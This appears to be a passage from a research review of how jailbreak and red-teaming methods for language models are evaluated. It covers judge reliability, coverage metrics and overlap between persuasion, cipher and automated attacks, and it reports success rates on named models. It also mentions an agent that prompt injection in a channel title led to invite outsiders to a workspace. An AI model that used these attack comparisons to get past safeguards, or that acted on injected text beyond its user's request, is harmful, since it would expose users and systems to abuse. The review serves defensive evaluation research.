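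In the published averages, CognitiveAttack leads GCG by 8 percentage points, but on the same models it leads by 23. GCG's average covers only eight models, which were easier targets than the other 22, so it makes GCG look more effective. The published averages also make GCG look much better than persuasion, but the difference on shared models is less than seven points.

In the third comparison, PAIR is slightly ahead of AutoDAN-Turbo on the six models on which both were tested. AutoDAN-Turbo appears nine points ahead overall because most of its best results, including 84% on Grok-3, came from models on which Zhou and colleagues did not run PAIR.

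### When the judge also guides the attack

In Metis, the same evaluator guides the attack and judges when the attack has succeeded. The attacker is therefore searching for whatever the evaluator will accept, which may include responses it accepts by mistake.

Zhou and colleagues checked the evaluator by asking five outside experts to label a random sample of conversations. The experts agreed with it 76.8% of the time on average, ranging from 70% for Claude 3.7 to 82% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3. Zhou and colleagues take this as support for their strict threshold, but an agreement rate doesn't show whether the evaluator's errors made the success rates too high or too low.

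The evaluator recorded 89.2% successes and 10.8% failures in the main test, and the experts disagreed with 23.2% of its verdicts in the sample. If the sample had about the same share of successes as the main test, at most 10.8 percentage points of that disagreement can be successes that the evaluator missed, so at least 12.4 points must be false successes. The experts' success rate would then be between 66% and 88%. An evaluator that called every conversation a success would agree with the experts at that same rate, so the actual evaluator's 76.8% agreement may be no better.

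The evaluator agreed with two other automated judges 85.1% and 81.6% of the time, more often than it agreed with people. This is limited evidence that its labels are correct, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found several cases in which judges almost unanimously disagreed with the human labels.

Metis's success rate on Claude 3.7 fell from 86% to 36% when GPT-5-chat became the evaluator. Zhou and colleagues name GPT-4o as their usual evaluator, but their table lists DeepSeek-R1 as the evaluator for the 86% result. They attribute such drops to weak feedback, which is plausible for the much smaller evaluator they discuss.

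That explanation doesn't fit GPT-5-chat well, since it did even worse than the small model on this target. When Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5-chat as the attacker, it did at least as well as DeepSeek-R1, so it could evidently analyse a refusal and plan around it. Perhaps it was a stricter judge that seldom awarded a 10.

Strictness may not explain the whole drop either. For Claude 3.7, where the experts agreed with 70% of the verdicts, the same arithmetic gives an expert success rate between 56% and 84%. GPT-5-chat would have to be considerably stricter than the experts to reach 36% on the same conversations. It may also have given less useful suggestions, perhaps because its safety training made it less likely to help with an attack.

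Zhou and colleagues could test whether the judge or the feedback caused the drop by having GPT-5-chat score the conversations guided by GPT-4o, and GPT-4o score those guided by GPT-5-chat. If GPT-5-chat marked only about 36% of the conversations guided by GPT-4o as successes, the judge would account for the drop. If it marked about 86%, the feedback would account for it.

A separate scorer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the final judge. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated an attack that generates many responses and picks the most promising one. Using a separate model to pick the response, instead of the final judge, lowered the success rate only modestly. But the two models shared a training method and had similar training data, so they probably made many of the same errors.

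*ATTCK-R* (2026) also uses one judge both to guide the attacker's search and to score the result, but it first compared three candidate judges with human labels on 279 conversations. It used the F1 score, which is high only when a judge finds most real violations and raises few false alarms. GPT-OSS-20B, the judge it chose, scored 86%, compared with 66% for GPT-4o mini and 62% for Qwen-3-8B. This comparison doesn't remove the circularity, but it shows how much less reliable another judge could have been.

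The persuasion experiment by Meincke and colleagues avoids this problem because the researchers wrote the prompts in advance, so the judge could not influence them. The correlation between its judge and human raters was about 0.73. This can't be compared with Metis's 76.8%, which is the share of yes-or-no verdicts that matched. Neither figure gives the rate of false alarms.

### How far judges can be trusted

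Souly and colleagues had already raised concerns about inflated success rates in 2024, in a paper about "empty jailbreaks", where a model stops refusing but provides nothing useful. The paper introduced the StrongREJECT judge, which scores the harmfulness of a response from 0 to 1. Researchers have since used it widely to decide which attacks work.

The audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* shows that StrongREJECT still counts harmless responses as harmful. Its researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models, kept the responses that StrongREJECT scored above 0.5, and had people label 6,642 of them. They report 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses, but the percentages printed beside these counts are swapped. If the counts are right, people judged only about 22% of the flagged responses to be harmful.

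They then tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. The judges would do better on a complete set of responses, because the sample left out everything that StrongREJECT had scored as safe, including most plain refusals. But the doubtful cases that remained are the ones that determine whether an attack's success rate is inflated.

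False alarms accumulate with repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, a method with three attempts has a 3% chance of at least one false success on a request that the model never answers. With 40 attempts the chance is 33%, and with 400, the number Zeng and colleagues allowed, it is 98%. The audit found this effect in Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 small variations of a request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request, whereas most automated testers stop at the first.

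Judges also make errors in the other direction. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated verdicts with human majority votes on 596 responses, using two measures. Precision is the share of flagged responses that were really harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flagged. Together they determine how far the reported rate will be from the true one:

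$$\text{reported rate} = \text{true rate} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}.$$

A classifier built for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it counted 17% more successes than the human voters did. Three general chat models had recalls from 0.06 to 0.65. The model with the lowest recall would report less than a tenth of the real successes, though most of the responses it flagged were harmful.

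*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares six candidate judges with three expert annotators. One small classifier missed 74% of jailbreaks, and a rule-based judge wrongly flagged 23% of the responses that weren't jailbreaks. At that rate, attacks that never worked would appear to succeed 23% of the time.

Rankings often change with the judge because judges' errors are not constant. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that scored 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge. They also show that a judge can be 80% accurate on two models with the same true failure rate of 50%, yet report 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it makes more false alarms on the first and misses more failures on the second.

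Success rates may also depend on what the judge reads. *TRAP* (2026) describes some judges that receive the original request, the attack prompt and the response, and others that never see the attack prompt. A persuasive appeal written to influence the target could also influence a judge that reads it. A judge that sees only the request and the response can't be influenced in this way.

### Compliance and a useful answer

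A study's results can agree very closely with human labels and still provide little evidence about practical danger. The people who labelled responses for *A Coin Flip for Safety* assessed whether the model was trying to comply, not whether its answer was correct, so they could label a program as harmful even if it wouldn't run.

A study can count an attack as successful when the model stops refusing, when it answers the request, or when its answer is correct and usable. For an insult, the second and third outcomes are the same, since the user either gets the insult or doesn't. For technical instructions, they can differ greatly, because the answer may be wrong or unusable. Yang and colleagues' "helpfulness rate" measures only the first outcome, because it checks for refusal phrases, and its list includes ordinary words such as "illegal" and "creativity". Their attack success rate and Zhou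 and colleagues' 10 out of 10 are meant to measure the second. Zhou and colleagues also require an answer that someone could act on, but their evaluator can only judge whether the answer looks usable.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* cites research finding that many supposed jailbreaks were invented or useless. It also cites cases in which models gave deliberately false answers that sounded harmful enough for a judge to count them as failures of safety training, although the user got nothing dangerous.

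Which outcome a study should measure depends on its question. Meincke and colleagues wanted to know whether social cues weaken refusal, which can be measured by how often models comply, whether or not their instructions work. Estimating how much a jailbreak would help a criminal requires experts to check whether the instructions work.

### What a study has to report

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they are measuring before they compare rates, check that the requests really break a stated policy, and report judge errors for each model and attack. Their check of ten supposedly harmful political requests in one collection found only one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Together with the conflicts above, their recommendations suggest that a success rate needs the following information before anyone can compare it with another:

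- the exact release of the target model, the date of the test, and the settings, including the maximum length of a response;
- the number and source of the requests, with the selection rule if the study used only part of a benchmark;
- the success rate after one attempt and after the full budget, with every turn and discarded prompt counted;
- the code, prompt-writing model and budget for each baseline, and averages that cover only the models on which every method ran;
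- the judge's version, instructions and threshold, whether it saw the attack prompt, and whether it also guided the search;
- false alarms and missed failures against human labels, for each target and method;
- whether a success means that the model complied or that someone confirmed its answer was correct.

Publishing a verdict for each attempt would let other researchers recalculate the success rate for a smaller budget or a different set of models. To apply a new judge, they would also need the responses, some of which may be too dangerous to publish. Zhou and colleagues plan to grant verified safety researchers access to their complete conversations on a case-by-case basis. The same arrangement would let an outside team score the Metis and CognitiveAttack baselines with one judge and see how much of the gap between 7.5% and 42.0% remains.

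## Coverage compared with standard adversarial prompting

Coverage is how much of the set of possible failures a method finds, which a success rate doesn't measure. Even if both teams had found that persuasion worked on 42.0% of requests to GPT-4o, using the same requests and the same judge, a developer still wouldn't know which failures persuasion exposes, or whether a standard method would have exposed the same ones with less effort.

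### High success with narrow coverage

A tester can report a high success rate by repeating one trick. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) measured how far success and coverage can diverge. The researchers tested prompt injections against AI agents, programs that use a language model to act through tools such as email and calendars. Their system has an "explore" component that looks for new kinds of failure and an "exploit" component that completes near misses and reproduces attacks that worked. They counted each distinct combination of harmful consequence, attack method and hiding place as one vulnerability.

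With only the exploit component, 45.5% of tests succeeded and the system found 24 vulnerabilities. With only the explore component, 40.0% succeeded but the system found 81 vulnerabilities. With both, 52.4% succeeded and it found 96. The exploit component found fewer partly because, on its own, it could use only the candidates from an initial survey of the agent. Still, choosing between the two components by success rate would have favored the one that found less than a third as many vulnerabilities.

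Defences can also rank differently on the two measures. PI-Guard lowered the success rate most, from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON lowered it only to 51.0%. But *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that MELON removed 18.8% of the distinct vulnerabilities and PI-Guard 12.5%. That difference is only about six vulnerabilities out of 96, so a second run might reverse it.

Damianakis and Psounis also explain why narrow testing makes a model look safer than it is. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of all classes of attack, and let $R_c$ be the share of scenarios in which the model holds out against an attacker who uses only class $c$. A test that tries only the classes in a smaller set $S$ measures

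$$\min_{c\in S} R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c\in\mathcal{C}} R_c.$$

The two sides are equal only if $S$ includes a class against which the model is weakest. If a model resists persuasion in 90% of scenarios and encodings in 40%, a test limited to persuasion gives a score of 90%.

Letting the attacker use any technique doesn't necessarily close gaps in coverage. Damianakis and Psounis cite a result in which an adaptive attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When limited to imitating the structure of a conversation, the attacker succeeded in 64%. The unrestricted attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

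Human testers' results show a similar difference between how widely a technique worked and how often it succeeded. In Giarrusso and colleagues' study of students in Rome, presenting a request in a harmless context was the only technique used in successful attacks on each of the nine tasks. But when students used one technique at a time, word-level changes and gradual poisoning of the conversation produced the most successes, with 12 each. More students tried the harmless context than any other technique, so it had more chances to succeed on every task.

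### Ways to measure coverage

The simplest measure of coverage counts the risk categories with at least one failure, and it reaches its maximum quickly. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), an automated tester for agents covered all nine risk categories and all 12 attack strategies within its first 500 successes. Of the 108 possible pairs of category and strategy, it had covered more than 95 for one kind of attack and more than 65 for another, and both numbers were still rising.

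Plain requests alone can sometimes achieve complete coverage by this measure. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports unsafe responses to plain requests in every hazard category, from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. With results like these, the measure could not distinguish persuasion from encodings, or either from using no technique at all.

Another measure is the average distance between successful prompts. For two prompts with embeddings $u$ and $v$, a common choice is the cosine distance,

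$$d(u,v)=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Zhou and colleagues used this measure to compare the strategies written by Metis, their self-monitoring attacker. The average distance was between 0.55 and 0.57 for different requests to the same model, and 0.43 for the same request to different models. They interpret these figures as a sign of novelty and adaptation. However, they give no distances for another attacker, so it is hard to tell whether 0.43 is large. Strategies for different requests may also differ because the requests cover different subjects. Like the wider vocabulary of persona-based prompts and the extra place names in expanded human prompts, these distances describe the attacks and not how the model failed.

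A more useful measure is the number of distinct failure types per query. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar measure, the number of unique confirmed vulnerabilities per unit of time. Counting queries instead makes the comparison depend less on hardware speed. Both measures require someone to decide when two failures are of the same type.

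Measured coverage can vary greatly with the level at which it is counted. Damianakis and Psounis use a taxonomy of prompt injections with six classes, which divide into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. A tester who succeeds with 13 sub-techniques spread over all six classes has covered 100% of the classes but about 10% of the sub-techniques.

The researchers' own tester, AutoPI, succeeded with more than 90% of the 34 techniques against the model Qwen3.6-35B. No competitor exceeded 65%, although one, CtH, had the highest success rate at equal cost. AutoPI has an advantage on coverage because it writes an attack for every entry in the taxonomy that the researchers use to score it. Its lead might be smaller with a different taxonomy.

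A count of types doesn't show whether most failures belong to one of them. He, Mitra and colleagues therefore also use the Gini–Simpson index,

$$D = 1-\sum_k p_k^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of failures of type $k$. It is the chance that two failures picked at random are of different types. If 91 of 100 failures are of one type and nine other types have one each, $D$ is 0.17. If the same ten types have ten failures each, it is 0.90.

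Two attacker models in one study scored almost the same for variety of method (0.674 and 0.663) but differed widely for variety of consequence (0.736 and 0.475). The lower-scoring model disguised its attacks in about as many ways but caused a narrower range of harms. A tester using psychological methods could also cover only a narrow range of harms by applying many persuasion principles to one kind of request.

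### Failures that only one method finds

To decide whether a cognitively inspired method is worth adding to standard tests, a developer needs to know what it finds that they miss. Suppose method A succeeds on 60 of 100 requests and method B on 40. Together they find

$$|A\cup B| = |A|+|B|-|A\cap B|.$$

If 35 requests are in both sets, the total is $60+40-35=65$, and B adds only five to what A found. If ten are in both, the total is $60+40-10=90$, and B adds 30. The published rates would be 60% and 40% either way.

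If success with A were independent of success with B, both methods would succeed on about 24 of the same requests ($0.6\times 0.4\times 100$), and at least one would succeed on 76. Compared with that baseline, an overlap of 35 suggests that the two methods mostly succeed on the same easy requests, while an overlap of 10 suggests that each does best where the other does badly.

A developer should also compare B with a second run of A. Responses vary between runs, so repeating A would probably find some new failures. If two runs of A find 80 requests and A with B finds 76, repeating A would have been a better use of the extra attempts.

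### Estimating how much testing has missed

None of these measures shows how many failure types remain undiscovered. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey missed. One tool they use is the Chao1 estimator, which is based on the number of types seen once, $f_1$, and the number seen twice, $f_2$. A large $f_1$ suggests that many types remain unseen.

If testing has found 30 failure types, 12 of them once and 6 twice, the estimate is

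$$30+\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}=30+\frac{12^2}{2\times 6}=42.$$

The reasoning assumes that each type $i$ turns up at random, $\lambda_i$ times on average over the whole test. The expected numbers of types seen zero times, once and twice are then

$$\sum_i e^{-\lambda_i},\qquad \sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i},\qquad \tfrac12\sum_i \lambda_i^2 e^{-\lambda_i}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the middle sum is at most twice the product of the other two. The expected number of unseen types is therefore at least $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where the observed counts replace their expected values. So 42 is a lower estimate, and the real total could be much higher if many types are very rare.

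Adaptive search violates the assumption that types turn up at fixed, random rates. The exploit component in *ASPIRE*, for example, is designed to reproduce confirmed vulnerabilities. If a similar tester repeats six of the 12 failure types it has seen once, it then has six types seen once and 12 seen twice, so the estimate falls to $30+36/24=31.5$. Testing appears almost complete, although the repeats gave no information about what other types might exist.

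A tester rewarded for novelty raises the estimate instead, because it avoids failures it has already seen. If 28 of its 30 types appear once and two appear twice, the estimate is 226. The target could be the same in all three cases, with the estimates differing because of how the tester chose its next prompt.

The judge's false alarms can also raise the estimate, because one that resembles no real failure may be counted as a new type seen once. Chao1 can only estimate types that the method had some chance of finding. If every prompt is a persuasive message in plain English, the estimate will exclude failures that require a cipher, however many tests are run.

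A tester could avoid some of these problems by reserving part of the budget for prompts drawn at random from a fixed collection and basing the estimate only on those. The rest of the budget could then go to the adaptive search for failures.

### Comparing methods model by model

The published tables rarely include overlap between methods, but they show that methods rank differently on different models. Zhou and colleagues tested CipherChat, which puts requests into a cipher, and PAP, Zeng and colleagues' persuasion method. Six models have HarmBench results for both methods, and the table also gives AdvBench results.

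| Target | Persuasion, HarmBench | Cipher, HarmBench | Persuasion, AdvBench | Cipher, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 16.0% | 0.0% | no result | 61.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 16.0% | 1.5% | no result | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5% | 68.0% | 26.5% | 55.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 40.0% | 44.5% | 36.0% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 10.0% | 24.5% | 32.0% |
| o1 | 0.0% | 35.0% | no result | 1.0% |

On HarmBench, persuasion and the cipher each had the higher success rate on three of the six models. Their averages were close, at 24.3% for persuasion and 26.5% for the cipher, but their results on individual models could differ widely. Persuasion did much better on GPT-4o, while on the reasoning model o1 it never worked and the cipher succeeded on about a third of requests.

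If both methods received the same requests, the difference between their success rates is the smallest share of requests on which only the better method can have succeeded. On GPT-4o, at least 32% of requests would therefore have worked with persuasion but not with the cipher. On o1, the cipher succeeded on 35% of requests, and persuasion failed on all of those in that test. A tester who used only one of the methods on both models would have missed many of the models' failures.

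This suggests that the methods complement each other, but doesn't prove it for any one model. On GPT-4o, the cipher broke 10% of requests and persuasion broke 42%, but some or all of those requests could be the same, so the two methods together could have broken anywhere from 42% to 52%. Other methods may also make both redundant. On o1, Metis succeeded on 76% of requests and X-Teaming, another conversational attacker, on 71%, so a tester who already had either may have broken the same requests without the cipher.

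Which method works better on a given model can also change with the benchmark. On AdvBench, the cipher beat persuasion on GPT-4o, while its success rate fell from 35% to 1% on o1 and rose from zero to 61% on Llama-3-8B. AdvBench contains different requests, but changes that large could also come from how the researchers ran the cipher. One method's advantage on a model may therefore be specific to a particular set of requests or a particular test.

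Yang and colleagues ran a larger comparison on 30 models. CognitiveAttack, their bias-based method, had the highest success rate on 25 of them. They name four exceptions, but their table contains a fifth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, where handwritten jailbreaks reached 58.8% and CognitiveAttack 56.2%. PAP, another persuasion method, did best on one of the five, Vicuna-7B, and standard methods did best on the other four.

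Three of those four wins were by less than three percentage points. The fourth was on the reasoning model QwQ-32B, where PAIR, the rewriting method, reached 57.5% and CognitiveAttack reached 46.0%. If PAIR ran on only 80 requests, as its rates on the commercial and reasoning models suggest, chance would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. If the two methods ran on different sets of requests, it would also be impossible to calculate how much their successes overlap. The result is a weak reason to keep PAIR in a test suite.

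Comparing PAIR with PAP is more informative, because neither had the benefit of Yang and colleagues' extensive training. PAIR averaged 30.3% over the 30 models and PAP 31.6%. Each did better on 14 models, and they tied on two. The results also differed by developer. PAP did better on all seven DeepSeek models in the table, while PAIR did better on five of the six OpenAI models and tied on the other.

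The winning method varies with the model's developer, a pattern that random fluctuations probably wouldn't produce. Each company's training may make its models more vulnerable to one method. But Zhou and colleagues found PAP slightly ahead of PAIR on GPT-4o, and the seven DeepSeek models are too closely related to count as seven independent results.

The evidence that persuasion fails on OpenAI's reasoning models is stronger. PAP scored zero on o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini in one study and on o1 in the other. A developer who tested those models only with PAP would have concluded that they were safe, although PAIR succeeded on 7.5% to 17.5% of requests to the three smaller models. Social cues can still affect reasoning models. Meincke and colleagues found an effect on GPT-5 mini with requests that it sometimes answered even without such cues.

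### Overlap request by request

No published study seems to report, for each request, whether a psychological method and a standard one succeeded. The closest is Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, which examines overlap between versions of the same attack. They define union coverage as the share of requests that at least one version breaks:

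$$\mathrm{UC}=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{v} S(v)\right|}{|P|},$$

where $S(v)$ is the set of requests that version $v$ breaks and $P$ is the full set.

PAIR was run on 100 HarmBench requests with each of its three standard templates, which use role-play, logical appeal and endorsement by an authority. After three rounds of rewriting against Mistral-7B, the templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests, and together they covered 88%. On the small model Qwen3-0.6B, the authority template was again the best, at 75%, and the three together covered 93%.

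Maple and colleagues conclude that the templates complement each other because they break different requests. Chance could explain this too. On Mistral-7B, the rates after a single round were 19%, 17% and 24%. If success with one template were unrelated to success with another, the three together would cover

$$1-(0.81\times 0.83\times 0.76)\approx 49\%,$$

and the actual figure was 48%. After three rounds, the same calculation predicts 93%, more than the observed 88%. The templates therefore overlap at least as much as unrelated methods would. To show that an appeal to authority reaches requests that role-play can't, the researchers would have to run the role-play template again and check that it gained less.

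The researchers also tested bijection learning, which teaches a model a substitution code through examples and then sends the request in that code. They used the same 100 requests as for PAIR, so the totals give some information about the overlap. On Mistral-7B, the 36 versions of bijection learning together succeeded on all 100 requests, including the 88 on which PAIR succeeded. On Qwen3-0.6B, the total was 85 for bijection learning and 93 for PAIR, so the two attacks had between 78 and 85 successes in common. PAIR succeeded on between eight and 15 requests that bijection learning did not, and bijection learning succeeded on at most seven that PAIR did not.

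Most of the apparent advantage of encodings on Mistral-7B had nothing to do with encoding. The researchers varied how many letters the code left unchanged, and the best setting left all 26 unchanged, so the request stayed in plain English with some examples in front of it. That setting succeeded on 95 of the 100 requests on Mistral-7B and accounted for 83 of the 85 successes on Qwen3-0.6B. The settings that did encode the request succeeded on only 12 requests on Qwen3-0.6B.

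The result for Llama-3.1-8B is clearer. The unencoded setting broke 31 requests, and a code that changed eight letters broke 16. Between them they broke 43 different requests. Only four were broken by both, about as many as expected by chance. The code broke 12 requests that six attempts in plain English with examples had not. The test was small, used one automatic judge and did not repeat the unencoded setting, but a comparison with persuasion needs this kind of evidence.

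PAIR is also an imperfect example of standard prompting. Researchers usually classify it as automatic rewriting, but two of its templates rely on authority and logical appeal, which persuasion researchers would count as persuasion techniques. When CognitiveAttack or PAP outperforms PAIR, PAIR may therefore have been using some of the same techniques.

A direct comparison could use data that most benchmark tests already produce. Researchers would run a persuasion method and an encoding method twice each on the same requests, with equal budgets and the same judge, and publish every verdict. The persuasion method would add coverage if one run of each method together succeeded on more requests than two runs of the encoding method. As *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends, researchers should say whether each percentage counts individual answers or requests with at least one success,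 because only counting by request can show which requests both methods succeeded on.

### What each family misses

Each family's gaps in coverage are easier to identify than how much the two families overlap. The taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis use treats a model's response as a series of decisions in which the model reads the text, attributes it to a source, recognises an instruction, weighs reasons to comply, judges the situation, and chooses a form of response. This sequence is a simplification and isn't meant to describe the order of processing inside the model.

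Persuasion mainly changes the reasons a model is given to comply, while role-play mainly changes the situation presented to it. Neither tests whether the model still recognises a harmful request written in a cipher or a rare language, or whether it resists the odd strings of characters that gradient methods produce, which no human persuader would write. A model could therefore resist every psychological technique and still fail on all of these.

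Encodings and optimised strings have the opposite weakness. They are usually sent in one message and don't change the relationship between the user and the model, so they can't reveal that a model becomes more compliant after agreeing to a smaller request. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's test, GPT-4o mini hardly ever answered the final requests about illegal activities when they were sent alone, but often did after the earlier messages. A tester who sent only single messages would have rated the model almost perfectly safe on those requests.

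Not all standard prompting has this weakness. X-Teaming conducts whole conversations, and an attacker model that rewrites requests can produce flattery or a claim of expertise without being told to use psychology, though it may not do so often enough. In Tava's experiment, few successes relied on claims of authority. A tester with a list of persuasion principles would at least have tried each one.

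Automated testers modelled on curiosity or memory depend less on a list of tactics, but they can explore only what their attacker model can write and their reward signal can detect. People notice failures that these automated testers would miss, such as the one-sided pictures of Friday prayers, but they can try far fewer prompts.

A failure can also go unmeasured because of the evaluator. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* includes a "Content Framing & Deception" category, which sounds closer to persuasion than most of the others, but it reports no results for that category because a limitation in the evaluator affected the attack. Among the remaining results, average success rates were highest for role-play and templates, and for attacks that wrap the request in a fixed structure, but readers can't tell where deceptive framing would have ranked.

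Most studies in both families also begin with a list of harmful requests. The 100% union coverage on Mistral-7B means that at least one attack succeeded for every request on a list of 100. It doesn't measure harms missing from the list, or harmful answers to ordinary questions. A more persuasive prompt or a better cipher can improve coverage of the list, but neither can add requests to it.

### Failures of the whole system

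Majumdar and colleagues think testing only the model is too narrow. They distinguish it from testing the surrounding system, and divide system testing into seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the first stage, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI. During design, it would ask how components might interact unexpectedly, and after release it would look for gradual changes in behaviour. Testing the model alone cannot find failures that arise only when agents work together, when people rely on a model, or when the environment changes.

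The paper offers an argument and a framework, but no experiment to show how many more failures cognitively inspired red-teaming would find than standard adversarial prompting. It also acknowledges that the approach would require cooperation between groups that seldom work together, and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer fully to AI.

The agent tests in *ASPIRE* provide some of the missing evidence. Three competing methods improved the hidden text but kept the user's task fixed, and succeeded in at most 0.7% of tests against a recent Gemini model. ASPIRE also chose the user's harmless request, the place to hide the text and the consequence to aim for. Its success rate ranged from 15.9% to 54.1%, depending on the attacker model, the benchmark and the design of the agent. When the researchers removed its map of how information moves through the agent, the rate fell to zero.

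The comparison is biased towards ASPIRE, because a tester that chooses its own goals can choose easier ones. But some of its findings would be hard to reach by testing a chatbot. In one case, the agent invited outsiders to a workspace because of text in the title of a channel that contained no messages. Persuasive wording may have helped, but the failure also required an agent that trusted the title and had permission to send invitations. A developer could prevent it by changing that permission, even if the model were still as easy to persuade.

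Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reality Check* that benchmarks, which mostly use single questions and replies, cannot account for how people interpret an answer and act on it. They propose combining red-teaming, to find failures, with field tests, to see how often those failures occur in regular use. Psychology has an obvious role in studying how people respond to models, but jailbreak research has mostly left this aside. Persuasion tests examine whether a person can influence a model, but a model can also mislead a person who trusts it too much. Neither a persuasion test nor a cipher test would record a failure when a user follows confident but wrong advice, because the exchange involves no attack or refusal.
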